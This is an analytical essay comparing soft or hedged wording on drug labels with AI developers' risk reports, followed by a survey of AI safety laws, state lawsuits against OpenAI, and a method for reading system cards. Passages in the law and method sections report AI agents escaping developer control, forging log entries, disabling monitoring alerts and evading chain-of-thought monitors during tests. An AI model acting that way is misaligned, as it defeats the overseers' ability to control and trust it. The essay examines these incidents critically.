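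Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. This legal risk is the penalty for candour that the theory section could only assume, and it applies to every risk report Anthropic publishes from now on. Shareholders can now compare the wording of each report with the prospectus, and sue if they find that the company knew more than it wrote.

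## Drug labels: frequency words, euphemism and overwarning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence for a drug label, the long document for doctors that comes with a medicine, and has to approve the text before the company can sell the drug. The SEC, by contrast, does not rule on whether a prospectus is accurate. Three well-known cases suggest that even an outsider's approval is not enough to prevent soft wording.

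### Who writes a drug label

The manufacturer drafts the label and negotiates every sentence with FDA staff, according to Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017). Dan Spyker, a former FDA medical officer, told Marketplace that the agency can insist on any text but tries to work with the company. Companies argue hard because the label shapes what they can advertise.

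Drug companies submit their trial results to the FDA patient by patient, so reviewers can redo the analysis instead of relying on the company's summary. US law also bans the sale of a drug if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular", and leaving out important facts can make labelling misleading. Courts can convict a responsible manager even if they didn't know about the problem. An AI developer, by contrast, approves its own system card.

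Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA couldn't order a company to rewrite the label of a drug already on sale. It could only negotiate or threaten to take the drug off the market.

### OxyContin: "believed to reduce"

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. According to the label, the tablets' delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". "Is believed" is both a hedge and a passive with no agent, so a doctor couldn't tell who believed this or why.

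Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. A Purdue company admitted this in an *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), part of its guilty plea in a federal court in Virginia. Two months before the approval, an FDA reviewer had judged OxyContin about as safe as ordinary oxycodone and added, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." Marketplace found that the label's reassurance about abuse was missing from a draft of December 1994 but present in one of August 1995. A lawyer who questioned Purdue's Robert Reder under oath said it had replaced a statement that the company had done no studies of abuse. If so, the label became more reassuring without any new study to support the change.

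The FDA did expect slow absorption to prevent the rush that abusers want, though, partly because doctors had used Purdue's slow-release morphine since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. Purdue Pharma (2017) also cites earlier research linking faster-acting drugs to more abuse. The hedge was therefore reasonable for tablets that people swallowed whole. But a Purdue study found that an abuser could extract about 68% of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet. The agreed statement doesn't date that study, so we can't tell from it whether Purdue knew this in 1995. The FDA knew that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but didn't expect the practice to spread.

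Nobody has established who wrote the sentence. Purdue says the FDA suggested it. Reder acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, but thought he had done so while on the phone to the agency. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review and later worked for Purdue, couldn't remember who wrote the sentence, which he called "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs".

Purdue's sales staff turned the label's hedged claim into a strong one. Some told doctors it meant that OxyContin had less potential for addiction, didn't cause a "buzz", and could even help to "weed out" addicts. Reder defended the label by saying "It doesn't say it definitely does". That was true, but it didn't help doctors who had heard only the sales pitch. The 1995 label also plainly stated that OxyContin's abuse liability was similar to morphine's, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office,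 which investigated in 2003. The sales staff were told to use the hedged claim instead.

By March 2000 Purdue's managers had reports of abuse from several communities. That November they qualified the sentence again, limiting it to tablets "when used properly for the management of pain". In July 2001 the FDA approved a new label that dropped the sentence and moved the comparison with morphine into a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The old label had warned that crushed tablets "could lead to" the release of a "potentially toxic" dose, and the new one changed these phrases to "leads to" and "potentially fatal". The old label had also called addiction rare in legitimate treatment, while the new one stated that no data could establish how often chronic pain patients became addicted.

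FDA officials told GAO that the original wording was "unfortunate" but reflected what they knew at the time. GAO listed the wording among the factors that may have contributed to abuse, but found the data too poor to measure how much each factor mattered. ProMarket argues that the revised label was still misleading because it made illegal use look like the only source of addiction.

### Antidepressants: "discontinuation"

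People who stop taking an antidepressant can suffer anxiety, dizziness, insomnia and sensations like electric shocks. Doctors call such a reaction withdrawal when it comes from stopping alcohol or heroin. In 1997, about ten years after the FDA approved the first of the most widely used class of antidepressants (SSRIs), an industry-sponsored panel called the antidepressant reaction a "discontinuation syndrome". Hengartner, Davies and Read (2019) say in *Antidepressant withdrawal* that the panel played down the problem. They are parties to this dispute, and Davies and Read wrote one of the reviews at its centre.

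The argument was sharpest in Britain over Seroxat, GlaxoSmithKline's brand of paroxetine. The product text called withdrawal symptoms "usually mild" and said that "symptomatic treatment is seldom warranted". In a letter, the Department of Health told the company to delete the second claim, because reports suggested that many patients had to go back on the drug. European regulators also rejected some manufacturers' proposed term, "discontinuation reactions", in favour of "withdrawal reactions". Patient leaflets continued to describe Seroxat as not addictive until the company agreed to drop the claim, as Pharmafile's *GSK to remove Seroxat ‘not addictive’ claim* (2003) reported.

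The milder word, "discontinuation," is defensible. *Rebound activation of 5-HT neurons following SSRI discontinuation* (2024) explains that many scientists prefer it partly because people who take SSRIs don't develop cravings or use them compulsively. "Withdrawal" makes many people think of addiction, which might lead a patient to refuse a drug they need. *A Focus on Abuse/Misuse and Withdrawal Issues with Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors* (2022) still calls "withdrawal" the more appropriate term, but distinguishes it from addiction.

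The factual claims that came with the word "discontinuation" probably did more harm than the word itself. For years, British and American guidelines described the symptoms as mild and over within a week or two. Hengartner and colleagues cite a study in which 55% of patients had symptoms for longer than two weeks. They warn that a family doctor who trusted the guidelines could mistake withdrawal for returning depression and raise the dose. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* still uses "discontinuation symptoms" but states that up to half of long-term users may have them, so the term does its readers little harm.

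Researchers also disagree about how common the symptoms are. Hengartner and colleagues estimated that 30–60% of people are affected. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) pooled 79 studies and found symptoms in 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant, but also in 17% of people who stopped a placebo. Severe symptoms affected about 3%. Either group could call its own figure "common".

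### Vioxx: a risk of unknown significance

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues (2000) reported heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They described the difference as a lower rate on naproxen, which draws attention to the old drug's benefit rather than the new drug's danger.

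The VIGOR paper counted 17 heart attacks on Vioxx, although Merck had already reported 20 to the FDA. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in 2005, and its authors replied that the other three had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart data. Merck argued that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart. Naproxen does affect clotting, but to explain 20 heart attacks against 4, it would have had to prevent four out of five, far more than aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

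In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx minimised the heart findings, and the next month it proposed adding them to the label under "Warnings". After months of negotiation, they appeared in April 2002 under "Precautions", a less alarming heading. The label included the VIGOR results, with 45 serious clotting events on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen. It also included combined results from two placebo-controlled studies of elderly patients, in which Vioxx patients had fewer such events (21 against 35) but more deaths from them (8 against 3). According to the label, the significance of these findings "is unknown".

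That hedge was defensible, since the results conflicted and doctors could see the numbers. The choice of heading is harder to defend, because a doctor skimming for dangers would look under "Warnings". In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found clotting events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

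### European frequency words

European regulators gave vague words fixed meanings. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, asked people what they thought the words meant.

| Word | Official share of patients affected | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 1 in 10 | 65% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 45% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 18% |
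| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 4% |

Only the average estimate for "very common" fell inside its official band, which has no upper limit. The average estimate for "rare" was 80 times the top of its band, and for "very rare" it was 400 times the top.

In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004), the same team then tested 120 patients at a heart clinic. The patients read about a side effect of a cholesterol drug, with its frequency given either as the official word or as a percentage. Constipation affects 2.5% of users. Patients who read "common" put the chance at 34%, and those who read the percentage put it at 8%. Pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation, affects 0.04%. Patients who read "rare" put the chance at 18%, and those who read the percentage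 put it at 2%, which is still about fifty times too high. Patients who read words also thought worse of the medicine.

European leaflets now often combine a word with a number, as in "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found in *Combined verbal and numerical expressions increase perceived risk of medicine side-effects* that people shown both thought the risk was higher than people shown only the number did. The reader experiments with climate and intelligence phrases showed that a word with a range beside it works better than the word alone, but the medicine trial suggests that the number alone may work better still, at least for small risks. "Up to 1 in 10" is also imprecise, because it covers side effects that affect 1 patient in 100 as well as those that affect 9 in 100.

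### Spin in trial reports

Labels depend on clinical trials, and the papers that report trials can also soften disappointing results. Researchers call it spin when authors present a result as more favourable than it is. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results for primary outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006, none of which had found a clear effect on the main outcome it was designed to measure. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in the titles of 18% of the papers. Common techniques were to emphasise a secondary result that looked better, or to treat the lack of a clear difference as proof that two treatments worked equally well.

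Boutron and colleagues later tested whether spin affects doctors. Their SPIIN trial (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either a cancer trial abstract that contained spin or the same abstract rewritten without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial. They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and been swayed anyway. The effect was small, and a trial with Japanese clinicians by Shinohara and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference.

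Boutron and colleagues could show that a trial's conclusion didn't match its results because a trial states its main outcome in advance and the paper reports the results. Readers of an undefined risk rating can't make that check. Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies' test reports seldom specify which result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without that, a reader who suspects spin can't demonstrate it.

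### Overwarning

Fear of lawsuits gives drug companies, like companies that sell shares, a reason to warn too much. A musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the manufacturer, claiming it should have warned her more strongly. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of the label didn't protect the manufacturer from her claim.

*A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) used a program to count the side effects listed on 5,602 US drug labels. The average was about 70 per label, the average for commonly prescribed drugs was about 100, and one label listed 525. A doctor can't discuss 100 possible reactions with a patient, and a list that includes nearly every complaint does little to help the doctor decide which ones the drug caused. The study didn't test what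 doctors took in from the labels, or how much of the length came from lawyers and how much from drugs that have many side effects.

A long list of warnings can still miss real dangers. *Insufficient correctness of package inserts for psychotropic drugs in Germany* reports that the leaflet for olanzapine, an antipsychotic, warns of sweating, tremor and anxiety on stopping suddenly, although the researchers found no data to support this. The leaflet omits overheating, for which they did find evidence.

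Plain warnings can also backfire. OxyContin's original label warned patients that crushing the tablets could release a toxic dose, and GAO thought this might have taught abusers how to misuse them. AI companies give a similar reason for withholding details of dangerous capabilities, and the OxyContin case suggests that the worry has some basis.

In 2006 the FDA redesigned drug labels to open with about half a page of highlights, followed by a table of contents, and to put the sections doctors use most near the front. Companies may list only adverse reactions that there is some basis to suspect the drug causes. Older drugs could keep the old format. The FDA surveyed doctors and held focus groups while designing the new format, which is good evidence of what doctors wanted. But there seems to be no trial showing that doctors prescribe more safely with it, and Duke and colleagues found long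 lists of adverse reactions five years after the change.

The evidence is better for a one-page table of numbers. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, randomly gave people either the usual text from drug advertisements or a table showing how many patients out of 100 had each outcome with and without the drug. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those with the table picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those with the usual text. The table worked because trials had supplied its numbers.

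### How far the comparison with AI documents holds

| Question | Drug label | System card or risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text? | A regulator, before sale | The developer |
| Who can check the raw data? | The regulator | The developer, and outsiders it admits |
| What supports the claims about ordinary failures? | Trials with a known number of patients | Tests with a known number of runs |
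| What supports the claims about the gravest dangers? | Trials if common enough, otherwise reports after sale | Mostly judgement |

The largest difference between drug labels and AI risk reports is the denominator, the number of people or attempts out of which something went wrong. A doctor who distrusted Merck's conclusion could divide 45 by the number of patients who took Vioxx. AI companies can publish denominators for ordinary failures, as Anthropic did for the break-ins during its hacking tests, but not for catastrophes. European-style frequency bands would make a company's estimate of catastrophic risk clearer but no better supported.

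Drug regulators also lack the data to calculate a rate of harm when the danger comes from deliberate misuse, so OxyContin is the closest parallel to an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. Patients in Purdue's trials took the tablets as instructed, so the trials couldn't show how many people would try to defeat the slow release. The FDA relied on the good record of a similar older drug, much as Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models. But OxyContin tablets contained far more oxycodone than ordinary oxycodone tablets, and prescriptions grew from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001. A good record with one product is weaker evidence about a stronger product that many more people use.

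Drugs also stay the same for decades, which gives evidence time to accumulate. Establishing the danger of Vioxx took several trials and more than five years on the market. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a rating such as "low" may never be tested against the kind of evidence that overturned Merck's "unknown".

Regulators approved these labels despite their soft wording, and the approval gave Purdue a defence. In 2017, when asked about its missing studies, the company still answered that the FDA had suggested the sentence. An AI company could later make a similar defence if its outside reviewer endorsed "very low" in the company's own words. But the FDA's reviewers also left a written record of what they thought the evidence would support, which prosecutors could compare with what Purdue's sales staff told doctors.

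## Laws and lawsuits that reach AI companies' safety statements

No regulator approves system cards, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made the largest AI developers write certain safety documents, and California now bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. States have also used older consumer protection laws to sue OpenAI over what it told the public about ChatGPT and its own testing. No court had ruled on the allegations in those lawsuits by early December 2026.

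### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers seldom publish how many operations they used, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company can meet the reporting requirement by putting this information in its system card, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)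 points out. The law doesn't specify how to express a result, so "very low" is as acceptable as a percentage.

The law bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. For example, if the people who wrote Anthropic's February 2026 rating for known weapons didn't know about the gap in its filters, they acted in good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on whether a careful company would have checked where its filters ran.

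Legislators added the good-faith exception late, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill's final changes. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions.

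Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably count only under the remaining category. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents forged some log entries during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that qualifies. The public won't see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them.

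### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

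The main difference is that New York will have a regulator with power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's Department of Financial Services as having broad authority to make and enforce rules under the act. The department might be able to require companies to attach a probability range to a word like "low", for example, without new legislation.

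The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2, 2026.

The detailed rules on reporting are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

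Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a model report on each new model in this class. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and set out the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It must also explain how the signatory decided to release the model. For each relevant test, it must include a few randomly chosen examples of the model's behaviour so that officials can judge the results themselves.

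The code doesn't require numbers, though. Companies can express their risk estimate as a percentage range, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. The public doesn't receive the model report. Companies have to publish a summary only if that would help to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union |
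|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force for eleven months | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties in force; power to fine four months old |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
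| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The claims include deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

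In its lawsuit, Florida also quotes the OpenAI team that tests for catastrophic risks as admitting that safety testing of GPT-4o was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaching state consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. The alleged risks include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging users to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice",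 according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users into ChatGPT, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". The reply describes OpenAI's safeguards but doesn't answer the charge that it had told consumers too little.

A general claim that a product is safe may be difficult to challenge in court because US courts often excuse "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. The vagueness that makes a risk rating uninformative can therefore also protect a company under consumer law. The states have tried to get around this by also alleging that OpenAI hid known dangers from consumers. Some of them also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values.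 Under such an order, OpenAI would have to do more than say "we do not believe" a model has dangerous goals.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 over OpenAI's statements about its own testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure enough to contain its models. These are the state's summaries, so much will depend on what OpenAI actually wrote. But a claim of constant oversight is much easier to disprove than a claim of safety, and the state can point to the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out.

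The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over more, the public may learn what its staff knew when they wrote their assurances.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California appeared to be singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the Hugging Face hack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri didn't say whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

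The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53, the law California wrote for AI. Under the unfair competition law, a state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. That law is stricter than SB 53 in that it has no general exception for good faith and covers statements on any subject. The unfair competition law also lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes, so the state could use SB 53 in the same case.

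Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), starts from incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control.

### What each rule rewards

The company in the theory section privately puts the chance of a serious accident at 12%. Under SB 53, publishing "1%" would be a false statement that it couldn't defend as honest. Publishing "12%" would be fairly safe, since the company's records would show that it sincerely held that estimate and had reasons for it. The legal risk of publishing "low" falls between the two. The word is hard to call false because the company never defined it, but the attorney general could argue that it misleads readers who take it to mean far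 less than 12%. The company could reply that people in health studies took even "rare" to mean about 10%. SB 53 therefore deters false numbers much more than vague words.

"We believe the risk is low" is safer still for the company, because it is false only if the company doesn't believe it. A court could still ask how the company formed the belief, as in securities law, and SB 53's requirement that a statement be reasonable suggests that the basis for the belief matters there too. A careful lawyer would want some testing behind every "we believe", but might also prefer that nobody write down a figure that contradicts it. SB 53 doesn't require a numerical estimate.

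SB 53 also gives staff a reason to say less outside the required documents. A company must summarise its risk assessments, but an employee who discusses catastrophe in an interview could make a statement that breaks the law, and can avoid that risk by declining. The lawsuits strengthen this incentive by using companies' statements against them. The Florida suit used the "squeezed" remark, and Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company could respond by disclosing fewer failures or by making fewer sweeping assurances, but only the second would help readers.

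Requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks gives them a reason to make weak promises. A company can breach "we will delay", but it can almost never breach "we would strongly consider pausing". Ambiguous wording can also protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a clear sentence would not have given it this defence.

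SB 53's rule on redactions has a similar gap. A company that writes "12%" and redacts it before publication must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years, but the rule doesn't apply if the company writes "low" in the first draft.

The European code closes more of these gaps by requiring companies to state what would undermine their justification. That is close to what Stein-Perlman found missing from companies' test reports. If a company writes that its argument would fail once a model could complete a certain laboratory procedure, a vague rating at the top of the report matters less. But a company could still write that the argument would fail "if capabilities increase significantly". The AI Office would then have to press for something more specific, and the public can't see whether it does.

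The size of the penalty also matters. In the theory section's invented example, a fine had to exceed $134 million even with routine inspections. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, while in the European Union a company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The European Commission can also demand documents and fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so it is more like the example's routine inspectors.

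Laws that require specific statements can also face a constitutional objection in the United States. xAI has challenged a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, thinks companies might use similar arguments against other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries without suing. A rule requiring a company to publish its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe would probably face a stronger objection than the training-data law, because the company would have to state a contested opinion.

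### Whether the wording has changed

Nobody appears to have compared the wording of system cards before and after these laws took effect, and there is little evidence from individual companies. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, a month after SB 53 made such frameworks binding. By Zhu's count, most of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That fits a company trimming promises that had become enforceable, but the 2024 revision, made before the law existed, showed the same pattern, and Anthropic attributed the 2026 rewrite to its rivals' behaviour.

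The timing fits even less well for xAI. By August 2025, before the governor signed SB 53, xAI had changed a commitment to outside testing into something it "may" do. The bill was already public, so xAI could have been preparing for it, but nothing shows that it was.

The law may have contributed to two improvements. In 2026 Anthropic committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction, which resembles what SB 53 requires. xAI released extensive documentation with Grok 4.6, perhaps partly because it now has a legal duty to publish. Neither change makes a risk rating more precise. The changes may also reflect other pressures that grew in 2026, including Anthropic's share sale, the Hugging Face attack and the release of more capable models.

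A better test would compare each developer's cards from before and after January 2026 with cards for models too small for SB 53 to cover. If hedges increased only in the cards for covered models, and mostly in sentences about catastrophic risk, the law would be a likely cause.

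## A method for reading a risk report

Anyone can work out how much a published sentence commits a company to, even without access to the company's files. The procedure below takes one sentence at a time. It is slow, so it suits the few sentences that state a document's conclusions, most of which are in the summary. Where the company doesn't supply an answer, the reader writes "not given" instead of guessing.

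### Nine steps

1. Find the claim and the exact model it covers. Copy out the sentence and note the model's version, its safeguards and the date. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a reassuring result for Fable may not hold for Mythos. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when the separate biology filters were off. Variants with full safeguards refused throughout.

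2. Ask what number or threshold each adjective stands for. In the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the label "CB-1" comes with a meaning: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That helps, although "meaningfully" then needs a definition of its own. The rating "low" comes with no number, so mark it undefined.

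3. Separate "we found no evidence" from "we tested this and ruled it out". Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.) The sentence would be true after a thousand hours of expert attempts, and equally true after one afternoon. Ruling something out takes a test that would probably have caught it.

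4. Find the test behind the claim. Note what the testers compared the result with, how many attempts they made and how hard they tried.

5. Put the missing person back into passive sentences. Rewrite the sentence so that a particular team or program does the action, and note what you would have to invent in order to do so.

6. Check whether a "could" has already happened. OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-6 Astra "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) In the paragraph before, it reports that the model can sometimes evade them when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. The "could" describes something OpenAI's staff had seen in tests.

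7. Compare the sentence with the previous version. Be alert to "continue" and "remains", which imply that nothing has changed. Also note the date on which you read the document, because companies edit these pages. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three days in September 2026, once to correct health test scores from a misconfigured test.

8. Compare it with what the company told other readers. On the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It adds that on a new test Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for an older model. OpenAI's caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability is in the system card, which fewer customers will open.

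9. Note any redactions and find out who reviewed the text. Ask what the reviewers saw, how long they had and whether the company could change or block their report. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and OpenAI supplied new versions of the model during that time.

### Checking the test

The fourth step takes the longest, because a comparison can look fair and still favour the new model. OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks with prompts from attacker models that it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which, as OpenAI points out, were therefore bound to do worse. OpenAI did take half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's patterns.

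A company can also compare its model with an outdated version of a rival's. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2024 compared Claude 3 Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI had since released newer versions, which beat Opus on more than half of the tests that both had taken. Chan didn't think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, and he still found Opus slightly better in his own use.

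A result of 0% means little without the number of attempts. If a model fails none of 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure. The sentence on OpenAI's launch page gives only the two percentages. A reader also needs to know whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar problems, which OpenAI clarified in the card six days after release.

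The same question applies to numerical claims such as "not statistically significant." OpenAI wrote that Astra was "on par with or better than" its predecessor across all safety evaluations. Later in the card, OpenAI reports a lower score on hateful requests involving images and adds that the drop is not statistically significant. Both statements can be true, since "on par" leaves room for small declines and the first statement may refer only to the table beside it.

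OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. It treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which made the standard for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. According to Chan, adding the stages together gave a significant effect for people who already had some expertise. He argues that the stages should be combined because an attacker needs to complete all five.

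### Three passages from September 2026

On September 1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research with Mythos 5.1 as low because the model is "well below" its human researchers and the model's ability to speed up research at Anthropic is "in line with current trends". The second reason means only that the new model brought no larger jump than Anthropic expected. The summary doesn't give the rate of the trend, which could be steep. If, to use invented figures, each new model made research a tenth faster, a model that raised the total speed-up from 1.9 times to 2.1 would be on trend, even though research would now be going at more than twice its original speed.

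The other steps turn up smaller gaps. Anthropic writes that it "continues" to rate this risk as low, but in February it rated the same danger "very low", so "continues" must refer to a later assessment. It also writes that METR's outside testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That is weaker than saying METR agreed, because the same findings can be consistent with several conclusions.

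The size of the speed-up, with a baseline and a range, would settle the matter. According to Mowshowitz, METR published an estimate about two months later of roughly 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. This doesn't make the September sentence false, since METR's estimate was for October and Anthropic may have had no good figure in September. But "in line with current trends" could describe research at nearly double speed as well as research at 1.1 times. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated its threshold for automated research as crossed when it released the next model. METR's wide range suggests that Anthropic would have needed to hedge a single figure too.

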